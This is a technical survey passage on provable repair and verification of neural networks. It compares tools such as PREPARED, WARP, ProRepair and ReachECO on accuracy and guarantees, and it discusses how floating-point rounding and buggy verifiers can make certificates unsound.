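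The tests on image classifiers did measure accuracy. Tao and Thakur took 50 foggy images that each network misclassified and required the right label for every image within a small distance. They also tested 200 versions of the same images with other amounts of fog. The competitors now included SABR and STAPS, two methods that train networks to be easier to certify. The results for a TinyImageNet classifier with 52 million parameters were as follows:

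| Method | Images certified, of 50 | Test accuracy | Other foggy versions correct, of 200 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 28.9% | – | – |
| PREPARED | 50 | 28.2% | 149 | 663 seconds |
| SABR loop | 50 | 20.2% | 192 | 230 seconds |
| STAPS loop | 50 | 20.8% | 191 | 112 seconds |
| DL2 loop | 47 | 22.8% | 190 | 4 hours (limit) |
| APRNN | 12 | 28.8% | 115 | 417 seconds |

PREPARED kept nearly all of the network's accuracy, but its repair generalised less well than those of the three training loops. It also reduced the share of test images with a provably stable, correct label from 20.5% to 16.8%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3% with PREPARED, to 73.6% with DL2 and to about 57% with the other two loops. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range for TinyImageNet and half that for CIFAR-10.

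PREPARED can handle networks of this size by leaving the early layers fixed and editing only the last few. Tao and Thakur also did this with a 12-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Before the repair, a verifier could certify 60 of 66 sentences against very small changes to their numerical representation. PREPARED made all 66 certifiable in 16 minutes, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. The DL2 loop reduced the number of certified sentences to 52.

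In another test, Tao and Thakur trained a network to predict the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then used PREPARED to make its predictions obey a physical law, conservation of mass. The violation fell from about 10^-5 to 10^-12, the same as in the simulation that supplied the data, but the average prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

In a later paper, *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) constrain a network's gradients instead of its outputs. They tested this method on image classifiers and on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

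### WARP and linear approximation

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers that adversarial rewording has misled. It changes the second-to-last layer, which has 768 by 768 weights in the paper's models. Other provable repair methods for such models adjust only the last layer, which has few weights when there are two or three classes.

WARP doesn't fix the modes or bound the output. It approximates each margin by its tangent, the linear function of the weights that has the same value and slope as the true margin at the current weights. It then repeats three steps:

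1. Compute the current margin and its slope for every text in two sets. The repair set contains misclassified texts, and the remain set contains texts whose labels should stay the same.
2. Find a small change to the weights for which the tangents predict margins of at least 1 on the repair set and 0.3 on the remain set. WARP can fall short on the repair set at this stage, but pays a penalty for doing so.
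3. Apply the change and compute the true margins. Stop if they are all at least 1 on the repair set.

The second step is a quadratic program, which is like a linear program but minimises a sum of squares. In the experiments, four to six rounds were enough.

The tangent approximates the true margin but doesn't bound it, so it can be too high. In the first example of this section, the true margin was 1.1 - ReLU(w + 0.6), and its tangent at w = 1 is 0.5 - w. Suppose we require a margin of 1.2. The tangent reaches 1.2 at w = -0.7, but the true margin there is only 1.1. PREPARED would use the lower bound 1.1 - U, with U ≥ w + 0.6 and U ≥ 0, and would correctly report that changing w can't achieve 1.2.

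PRDNN uses the same tangents as WARP, but its second channel makes them exact, and APRNN makes them exact by keeping the modes fixed. WARP uses an ordinary network with neither feature, so it has to check the result afterwards. For a finite list of texts, running the network on each text is enough, and the check is exact. This would not prove anything about a continuous region.

Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT. The models had to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). WARP corrected the models' labels for every text in the repair sets, which contained between 47 and 108 texts, and every text in the remain sets kept its label. But on SST-2, 2 of 800 margins for DistilBERT and 14 of 800 for BERT were below the required 0.3, because the tangent approximations were slightly inaccurate.

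Hsu and colleagues also measured accuracy on adversarial texts outside the repair set and on ordinary texts that the network had labelled correctly just before the repair:

| Task and model | Adversarial texts, original network | Adversarial texts, full fine-tuning | Adversarial texts, WARP | Ordinary texts, full fine-tuning | Ordinary texts, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 22.3% | 50.2% | 69.0% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
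| SST-2, BERT | 23.2% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 37.4% | 36.3% | 44.1% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| RTE, BERT | 39.3% | 40.1% | 47.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% |

WARP generalised best to new adversarial texts in all four cases, but on RTE, which has only two labels, it classified fewer than 50% of them correctly. It also changed the labels of 7% to 16% of the ordinary texts. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes fewer numbers, changed the labels of at most 3% of the ordinary texts but corrected only 46% to 92% of the repair set.

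The size of the remain set has a large effect on these figures. Without a remain set, WARP raised DistilBERT's accuracy on adversarial SST-2 texts to 79.5%, but only 0.8% of ordinary texts kept their correct labels. Swapping the two labels on every text would have had almost the same effect, because the network had labelled 20.9% of the adversarial texts correctly just before this step. With 2,400 texts in the remain set instead of 800, 95.8% of ordinary texts kept their correct labels, and accuracy on adversarial texts was 64.3%.

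## How can verified bounds steer a repair to the right label?

APRNN and PRDNN mostly change a network's last few layers, which also changes how it classifies the features of every other input. On one backdoored image classifier, APRNN corrected all the listed images, but accuracy fell by nearly 40 percentage points. Ma and colleagues use this case in their 2025 paper to motivate their tool, ProRepair, which keeps the classifier head fixed and retrains the feature extractor. On the same classifier, ProRepair lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

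If the head stays fixed, the set of feature vectors that lead to the desired label doesn't change. The repair only has to move the faulty input's features into that set, and linear bounds on the margins show which way to move them.

### Searching for a proxy box

ProRepair looks for one small box of features, close to those of the faulty input, in which the head provably gives the wanted label. Ma and colleagues call this a proxy box. ProRepair doesn't compute the whole set of features that give that label, because tools such as PREMAP and INVPROP need a bounded box to start from, and features can take any value. These tools would also return a general polytope, and finding the nearest point of a polytope takes a linear program.

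The search starts with a box centred on the faulty input's features, in which each feature may differ from the centre by at most a radius r. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute a linear lower bound α·h + β on each margin over the current box, using auto_LiRPA, and concretise it.
2. If none of the minima is negative, stop. The current box is the proxy box.
3. Otherwise, add up the coefficients α of the margins whose minimum is negative. Move the centre by r along every feature, upwards where the total coefficient is positive and downwards where it is negative.

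The third step comes from a harder problem, which is to find the point in the box where the margins fall short of zero by the least in total. The head may contain ReLUs, and a margin may be negative in one part of the box and positive in another. ProRepair therefore replaces each margin with its linear bound, drops the margins that the bounds already prove and treats the others as negative throughout the box. What remains is to maximise a linear function over a box. The maximum always lies at a corner, which gives a formula for the shift:

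new centre = old centre + r·sign(sum of the α)

This needs no solver, and ProRepair can search for the boxes of many faulty inputs in parallel. But the formula uses only the signs of the coefficients, so a feature that hardly affects the margin moves as far as the most important one, and the box can end up further away than necessary.

We can illustrate the search with the small network, using its original constant of -3.5 in yB. It gives label A everywhere in the square, so we need an input outside the square. At x1 = 2.5, x2 = 0, both activations are 2.5, so yB is 1.5 and the label is B. Suppose A is the right label, and let r = 0.1.

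- In the first box, both activations lie between 2.4 and 2.6. A's margin over B, 3.5 - h1 - h2, is at least 3.5 - 2.6 - 2.6 = -1.7. A's margin over C is at least 2.3, so the search can ignore it.
- Both coefficients of the margin over B are -1, so each shift lowers both features by 0.1 and raises the bound by 0.2.
- After eight shifts the bound is -0.1. After nine it is 0.1, and the centre is (1.6, 1.6).

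Here the head is linear, so the bound is exact and its coefficients never change. With ReLUs in the head, every new box needs new bounds. ProRepair includes one layer of activation functions in the head for small networks and two for larger ones.

### Moving the features into the box

ProRepair then trains the extractor by gradient descent to reduce the straight-line distance between the features and the centre of the proxy box. If there are several faulty inputs, each has its own box, and the training reduces the average distance.

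Ma and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most r, the network gives the input the wanted label, or at worst ties it with another label, because they accept a margin of zero. No single feature can then differ from its value at the centre by more than r, so the features lie in the box, where the bounds guarantee that no margin is negative.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With s features, the corners of the box lie r·√s from the centre, or 10r for 100 features. Ma and colleagues also prove that the distance to the centre exceeds the distance to the box by at most r·√s, so the two distances stay close when r is small.

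They aim for the centre of the box because, they argue, the distance to the box and its gradient both shrink as the features approach the surface, so training may stall just outside. This is true of the squared distance, but the gradient of the straight-line distance keeps the same length right up to the surface, so the argument is weaker in that case. Aiming for the centre still leaves some room on every side.

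In the small network, changing the weight of x1 from 1 to 0.64 in both pre-activations moves the features for the input (2.5, 0) to (1.6, 1.6), which is exactly the centre. The margin over B is then 0.3, and the label is A.

The repair may have damaged the original guarantee, so we check the square again. Both pre-activations now lie between -1.64 and 1.64, and the upper line for each neuron is 0.5·z + 0.82:

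- A's margin over B is at least 1.86 - 0.64·x1, which is never below 1.22.
- A's margin over C is at least 1.68 - 0.32·x1 + 0.5·x2, using the lower line with k = 0. This is never below 0.86.

Both bounds were 0.5 before the repair, so the repair strengthened the guarantee for the square. It also changes other labels outside the square. Where x2 = 0, every input with x1 between 1.75 and about 2.73 used to get label B and now gets A. Whether this is good generalisation or new damage depends on the true labels of those inputs.

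ProRepair runs the network on the listed inputs after each training step and stops as soon as all the labels are right, even if it hasn't reached the centre. If both weights of x1 fall together, training stops when they are just below 0.7, before the features enter the box. So in point repair the box only guides the search, and the guarantee comes from running the network on the listed inputs.

Unlike a linear program, this method doesn't look for the smallest change and can't prove that no repair exists. The distance it minimises also includes no penalty for changing the labels of other inputs. The method has the advantage of needing no training data, but its effect on accuracy has to be measured.

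Ma and colleagues tested the benefit of the boxes by replacing them with single target points, found by following the gradient of the margins. Accuracy stayed high with both methods, but the boxes gave much better generalisation. One likely reason is that a target point can lie at the edge of the set with the wanted label, while a box's centre is surrounded by points proven to have that label. Generalisation improved as they increased r from very small values and fell slightly at r = 2, where the relaxation is looser. They used r = 0.5 for backdoors and r = 0.1 for everything else.

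### How well point repair generalises

The first test used MNIST-C, a collection of MNIST test digits altered in 15 ways, such as fog, blur or added lines. For each type, Ma and colleagues repaired a network on up to 100 images, then measured generalisation on 9,000 others with the same alteration. The averages for a network with six layers of 100 neurons were:

| Tool | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other altered digits | Repair time |
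|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.29% | 75.26% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 1.6 seconds |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 100 seconds |
| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 5 seconds |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 1,921 seconds |

REASSURE's patches corrected the listed images and almost no others, as in the tests by Tao and colleagues. ProRepair improved accuracy most where the network had been least accurate. On foggy digits, it raised accuracy from 23% to 82%, while APRNN reached 56%.

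The clean digits in this test include the unaltered versions of the 100 repaired ones. This could inflate the accuracy figures, but by at most one percentage point, because the test has 10,000 images.

The backdoor tests used larger networks and only 50 wrongly labelled images for each repair. A repair had to restore the right label, which is harder than avoiding the attacker's. Ma and colleagues added two tools without guarantees, SEAM and I-REPAIR, and gave each of them 1% of the clean training data. The table shows averages over three kinds of trigger for ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10:

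| Tool | Listed images corrected | Accuracy on clean images | Other triggered images correct | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 94.3% | 10.7% | – |
| ProRepair | 100% | 91.0% | 73.4% | 1.3 seconds |
| APRNN | 100% | 87.6% | 20.6% | 1,113 seconds |
| PRDNN | 100% | 88.2% | 23.9% | 5,242 seconds |
| SEAM | 76% | 56.6% | 30.4% | 3.2 seconds |
| I-REPAIR | 26% | 88.4% | 25.7% | 4.0 seconds |

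APRNN kept slightly more accuracy than ProRepair for two of the three triggers. Its average is lower because of the third trigger, a faint noise pattern spread over the whole image. For each trigger, APRNN corrected few of the other triggered images.

Across all 24 combinations of network, dataset and trigger, ProRepair lowered accuracy by just under two points on average and raised the share of correctly labelled triggered images to about 73%. It took between 1.2 and 2.3 seconds. APRNN found no repair in two cases, and PRDNN ran out of memory in three. Both could change only part of one layer in networks of this size, because repairing a whole layer would have taken too much memory. This put them at a disadvantage against ProRepair, which trains the entire extractor.

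ProRepair's weakest results were on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With the noise pattern as the trigger, about 30% of the other triggered images got the right label after the repair. So the guarantee for the 50 listed images doesn't mean the backdoor is gone.

ProRepair doesn't hold neurons in fixed modes, so it also works with smooth activation functions. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with tanh activations, it raised the share of correctly labelled triggered images from 13% to 82%, but accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.5%.

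The paper has no comparison with CARE or VeRe. CARE and VeRe's published backdoor results can't be compared with the paper's because they count how often the attacker's label appears rather than how often the right label does.

### From one input to a region

In region repair, the features of infinitely many inputs have to move. ProRepair turns this into a series of point repairs:

1. Compute linear lower bounds on the margins over the whole input box, and add up those with a negative minimum. Find the input where this sum is lowest.
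2. Run the network on that input. If the label is wrong, correct it by point repair.
3. Compute the bounds again with the new weights. If none of the minima is negative, return the repaired network.
4. Otherwise, cut each unproved box in half and repeat the procedure for all the parts.

Correcting the worst input often corrects its neighbours as well, since a network's output changes continuously.

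ProRepair cuts the input range with the highest refine score. An input's score is the width of its range times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients in the unproved bounds. The score multiplies the two because an input matters little if its range is narrow or if it hardly affects the margin.

Suppose the small network should give label A wherever x1 lies between -2.5 and 2.5 and x2 between -0.5 and 0.5. With the original weights, A's margin over B is at least 0.5 - x1. This bound is lowest at x1 = 2.5 for any x2, so we can take x2 = 0. That point is the faulty input from before, so the same point repair applies and lowers the weights of x1 to 0.64.

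The new bound is 1.4 - 0.64·x1, which still falls to -0.2 at x1 = 2.5. The network now classifies that input correctly, with a margin of 0.3, so it needs no repair there. The refine score is 5·0.64 = 3.2 for x1 and 0 for x2, so ProRepair cuts the box at x1 = 0. This narrows the neurons' ranges and raises the bound, so the margin over B is at least 2.69 on the left half and 0.11 on the right. The margin over C is at least 1.45 + x2 on the whole box (with k = 0.5), which completes the proof.

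Region repair is sound because ProRepair returns a network only if a final check with fresh bounds verifies every part. Poor choices of proxy boxes, suggested inputs or refine scores therefore can't make the result wrong, but they can make the repair fail. ProRepair stops without returning a network when it has more than 10,000 parts or when a point repair doesn't succeed.

### How region repair performed

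Ma and colleagues tested region repair on 36 ACAS Xu networks, requiring each network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. ProRepair repaired all 36, while APRNN repaired eight. ProRepair took 4.4 seconds on average and at most 21, while each successful APRNN repair took 20 to 26 seconds. For APRNN, Ma and colleagues split the region by hand into more than 500 parts. ProRepair split it automatically, usually into 100 to 150 parts.

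Linear bounds alone could not complete some of these proofs, so ProRepair called a complete verifier when the number of parts reached 100 and again each time that number doubled. When Ma and colleagues chose the cuts by width alone, ProRepair repaired 34 networks and took 7.5 seconds on average.

Ma and colleagues didn't measure the repaired ACAS Xu networks' accuracy because the training and test data are not public, so these results don't show how well the networks still steer.

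They did measure accuracy in the robustness tests, where each repair had to guarantee the label of one image while some of its pixels varied. With 16 varying pixels on MNIST, APRNN lost up to 20 points of accuracy and took more than 12,000 seconds on average. ProRepair took less than a second and had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, APRNN could handle at most nine varying pixel values, while ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 tasks with 160.

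These tests also show how much the repair depends on the quality of the bounds. Ma and colleagues ran ProRepair with three ways of computing them, from the loosest to the tightest. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of 50 on CIFAR-10:

| Bounds | 20 varying values | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 49 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| CROWN-Forward, a less precise linear method | 50 | 48 | 45 | 34 |
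| auto_LiRPA | 50 | 49 | 48 | 41 |

With looser bounds, ProRepair keeps cutting boxes that may already be correct. The gap between the first and last rows therefore directly measures how much a repair gains from tighter linear bounds.

ProRepair can also handle all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. It succeeded in 49 of 50 such tasks, but each pixel could change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the limit in the usual robustness test. PREPARED also handles full images and covers changes of 1/255 on TinyImageNet, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, and it's not known which works better.

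### Bounds that pull features together

Some requirements don't specify a label. For example, a fair loan classifier should give the same decision to two applicants who differ only in gender. ProF, the tool from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, adapts the idea to this case. Because there is no target box, ProF computes the range of each feature over a set of similar applicants and trains the extractor to narrow these ranges. If every range shrank to a single point, all the applicants in the set would get the same decision.

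Gradient descent rarely gets that far, so ProF, unlike ProRepair, also changes the classifier head, the network's last layer. It does this by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This step provides the guarantee. To protect accuracy, ProF's training includes the ordinary loss on a small set of clean data.

The paper's small example shows why ProF uses linear bounds in the second step. Its network computes

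y = 1 - 0.1·ReLU(x1 + 6·x2) - 0.1·ReLU(x1 - 6·x2)

and gives a positive decision when y is at least 0. Here x1 is the protected attribute, from 0 to 8, and x2 varies between -1 and 1. An applicant at (4, 0) scores 0.2, but a similar one at (8, 1) scores -0.6. Interval arithmetic allows both activations to reach 14 at once, which gives a minimum of -1.8, although the true minimum is -0.6. If we repaired the network by raising its constant until every score was at least 0, the intervals would demand an increase of 1.8, three times what is necessary.

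Averaged over four datasets, ProF removed 95.9% of the unfair decisions on the full data and 93.2% on the whole input space, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best earlier method. The guarantee covers only the sets around the samples used in the repair, so the remaining unfair decisions lie outside those sets.

### Must the loop end?

ProRepair's region repair belongs to a large family of methods called counterexample-guided repair, which find counterexamples, correct them and check again. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies whether such a loop must end.

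In their version, each round keeps all earlier counterexamples and finds the weights that correct every one of them while minimizing an objective, such as the training loss or the size of the change. If the loop ends, the result is also the best possible repair under that objective, because any weights with a lower value would get at least one of the collected counterexamples wrong and so fail the full requirement.

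Whether it ends depends on the model and on which counterexamples the verifier returns:

| Model and input set | Counterexample in each round | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, polytope | The worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, box | The worst one | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded set | The worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded set | The worst one | No |
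| Any model, even a linear one | Any one | No |

For a linear model, the worst input is always a corner of the input set. The set has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one that the loop has already corrected, and the repair is complete. The same argument works for a single neuron. But in a deeper network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change.

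The example in the last row of the table is the model θ - x, which has one adjustable number θ and must output at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The best repair is the smallest θ in absolute value that meets this requirement, which is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample gives x = 1, and one round is enough. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds might instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each round then raises θ just far enough to correct the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2 and the loop runs forever.

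Requiring slightly more than necessary prevents this. If each round has to raise the output to at least 0.01 at every known counterexample, θ grows by more than 0.01 each time, and the loop ends within 100 rounds. This also works for neural networks on a bounded input set if the weights stay within fixed limits. These limits also bound how steeply a margin can change, say to L per unit of distance. If every known counterexample now has a margin of at least δ, a new one must lie more than δ/L away from all of them. A bounded set can contain only finitely many such points, so the loop must end.

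That number can be enormous for an image with hundreds of pixels. The argument also holds only if every round finds suitable weights, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

In practice, the theoretical problem seems to matter little. Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with two versions of the same verifier, one that returned the worst counterexample and one that stopped at the first. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but they took so long to find that stopping at the first was usually faster overall. On MNIST, starting with an adversarial attack saved even more time. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse counterexamples. The verifier was still needed for the final proof, and it often found a few counterexamples that the attack had missed.

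ProRepair sets limits on its rounds and parts, so it always stops, with or without a repair. It doesn't keep its old counterexamples, so a later round can undo an earlier correction, although the final check would detect this.

### Repairing controllers

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the repair loop to controllers that repeatedly choose actions, each of which changes the state of a vehicle or robot. The counterexamples are starting states that lead to a violation. If a verifier supplies them and the loop ends, the repaired controller is safe, but again the loop is not guaranteed to end.

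The main difficulty is that the wrong action may come long before the accident. When a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, no correction to its braking at that moment will help. In November 2026, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, presented a tool called ReachECO that looks for the point where a change can still help:

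1. Compute boxes that contain every state the system can reach, one step at a time.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, look for other actions that keep the system safe for the required number of steps.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for actions that keep it safe for one step more.
4. Combine the new actions for all the failures, change the controller and resume the check from the earliest step that the changes affect.

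ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Because the action in each cell is known exactly, ReachECO doesn't need bounds on neurons. Kresse and colleagues prove that it always ends, given finitely many cells, actions and time steps. If it tries all the actions, it also finds a repair whenever one exists that its boxes are tight enough to certify. They point out that repair by fine-tuning lacks such guarantees.

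They first tested ReachECO on cruise control, where a car must not hit the slower one ahead. Given only that collisions are unsafe, it made all five controllers provably safe in about 19 seconds each. After fine-tuning with a method called STLGym, none of the controllers was safe in every simulated run. When ReachECO was also given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, it took two seconds and changed the action in about 8% of the cells. A loop of verification and fine-tuning with the same information took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of them.

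In a second task, a spacecraft had to dock safely. One controller was safe in 76% of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO repaired it in about an hour by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the third task, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs hardly ever visited some of these cells. The changes there may have removed rare faults, or the boxes may have been too loose to prove that the original controller was safe. Either way, changing a few actions produced a safety proof that the original controller lacked.

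All three tasks involve only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important challenge.

Another paper from the same month repairs the proof along with the controller. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. At every safe state x, its value one step later must be at most λ·B(x), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. B therefore starts at or below 0 and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate, because B may not be positive there.

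Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, restrict the repair to a box around the new obstacle. They first use linear programming to adjust only the certificate, which is also a neural network. If that fails, they adjust the controller and the certificate together, and as a last resort they retrain both within the box. The old controller and certificate stay in use outside the box.

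The two certificates also have to fit together where the system enters or leaves the box. Lv and colleagues check this with upper and lower bounds. When the system enters, for example, the highest value of the new certificate just inside the box must be no more than λ times the lowest value of the old one just outside. (They may first multiply the new certificate by a positive constant, which doesn't affect its validity.)

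In tests on four control tasks with five new obstacles, the method restored safety in every case and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times as fast. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals, which could drive through the places where the obstacles now stood.

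## When can a certificate or a repair mislead?

A certificate proves a property for one set of inputs and one set of weights, and it usually assumes exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its numbers, receives inputs from outside the set and may get new weights after the proof. If the verifier has a bug, the proof itself may be invalid.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. If a result needs more digits, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest number it can store. Near one billion, single-precision numbers are 64 apart, so adding 2.5 to a billion gives exactly a billion.

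Suppose the score of C in the small network, yC = h2 - h1 - 2.5, had two more terms, minus one billion and plus one billion. In exact arithmetic they cancel, and every input in the square still gets label A. In single precision, the result depends on the order of the additions. At x1 = 1, x2 = -1, where h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, two possible orders give different labels:

- If the computer adds the two large terms first, they cancel. Then yC = 2 - 0 - 2.5 = -0.5, and the label is A.
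- If it starts with -2.5 and subtracts a billion, the result rounds to minus one billion. Adding a billion gives 0, so the constant -2.5 has vanished. Then yC = 2, and the label is C.

The second order gives label C on 37.5% of the square. In double precision, both orders give the right label.

The order of additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network handles at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this by modifying an MNIST network so that its labels depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time.

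All eight verifiers in the study, including DeepPoly and β-CROWN, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the five modified networks. (One of those two never misbehaved in the eight environments tried, although other orders of addition would trigger it.)

These networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much rounding matters in ordinary ones. It tests a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has been formally proven correct. The certifier uses a number L that limits how fast a margin can change with distance, and it certifies an image if the margin is greater than L times the allowed distance.

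On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 4·10^-8 and 2·10^-6, which are far too small to matter. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search among real 8-bit images found none. Murray then changed the MNIST network's weights to magnify its rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But for 24 of these, Murray found an image within the allowed distance that the network labeled differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. The search may have missed others.

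Rounding is a small risk for a network from a trusted source, unless its margins are close to zero. If an attacker could have chosen the weights, a proof in exact arithmetic isn't enough, even if the verifier has no bugs.

### Outward rounding and its cost

The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, -2.5 minus a billion lies between -1,000,000,064 and -1,000,000,000. Adding a billion gives a range from -64 to 0, which contains both the exact result, -2.5, and the rounded one, 0. The verifier then can't certify the square, which is correct because the deployed network fails there.

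This works only if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the deployed network. If the verifier adds the two large terms first, it gets exactly -2.5 and certifies the square, although the network may fail when it uses the other order. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed network if it follows the network's precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the worst one, which the paper conjectures to be NP-hard. Practical soundness therefore probably requires a deployment environment that always computes the same way.

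Linear formulas, like ranges, must account for rounding error. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The verifier can store each coefficient as a small interval, or it can add a new error term to the formula after each operation. The paper's method took less than 0.1 seconds per evaluation on networks with up to 4,096 hidden neurons. For small input ranges, its output ranges were about 108 times narrower than those of plain interval arithmetic, so accounting for rounding need not make a verifier slow or imprecise.

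In single precision, however, accounting for rounding can mean that a tool certifies far fewer images. Murray measured the share of test images that a network labelled correctly and a tool could certify, with and without accounting for rounding. The table compares DeepPoly with Murray's method, which subtracts a bound on the total rounding error from the margin. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

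| Dataset | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, single precision | Lipschitz method, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz method, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, balanced | 54.5% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

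DeepPoly loses more because it adds an error term for every multiplication, and these terms accumulate from layer to layer. The table even understates its losses, since Murray used a version that counts only part of the rounding error. (The two methods use input sets of different shapes, so their results are not directly comparable.)

Neither method lost any certificates in double precision, but neither could certify anything in half precision. Running the deployed network in double precision is therefore the simplest way to keep the certificates, if the system can support it. The verifier must still account for rounding, but α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all assume exact arithmetic, according to Murray.

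### Wrong verdicts

The yearly competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools still gave wrong answers in the main track in 2026. Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every error is a false proof. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 errors, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck, the tool written with Claude Code, had none.

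Rounding makes some of these verdicts hard to judge. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of 10^-6. With the tolerance, errors rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, which only samples inputs and whose developer calls its proofs unsound. Without SobolBox, they rose from seven to 58. On the SoundnessBench questions, the organisers accepted 18 proofs by CORA and 12 by NeuralSAT in the exact scoring but counted all 30 as wrong when they allowed the tolerance.

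A tolerance can make a true property count as false, so the organisers changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If its output misses a violation by no more than 10^-4, the tool that submitted it gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

Even with this rule, a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using questions with known answers. SoundnessBench contains planted faults, and SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, half of which have a solution. All of SuperSimple's errors were on SAT ReLU. On the 60 SoundnessBench questions of 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties, found 45 counterexamples and made its only error, while NeuralSAT made eight errors.

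The Vision Transformer benchmark has the opposite weakness, because its designers removed most of the images for which an attack had found a counterexample. A tool that answered "proved" every time would probably go undetected. ACT's 200 proofs there are therefore weak evidence that it can handle such networks, especially since it made errors on other benchmarks. ACT includes a safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. This check can reveal bugs, but passing it doesn't prove that the bounds are sound.

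### Proofs that another program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code (2025)* describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. The verifier can instead output a proof of its result for a much simpler program to check. Then only the checker has to be trustworthy.

Such a proof is a tree with one branch for each case, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification (2025)* describes. At the end of each branch is a list of multipliers which shows that the constraints contradict each other. Take the small network with -2.5 in yB, in the case where z1 and z2 are both at least 0:

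- A counterexample needs a margin of at most 0, so 2.5 - 2·x1 ≤ 0.
- The square requires x1 - 1 ≤ 0.
- Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible.

The proof for this case consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. Finding them may take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply and add. The tree can also contain lemmas, which derive a bound on one neuron from a bound on another, and the checker has to confirm these too.

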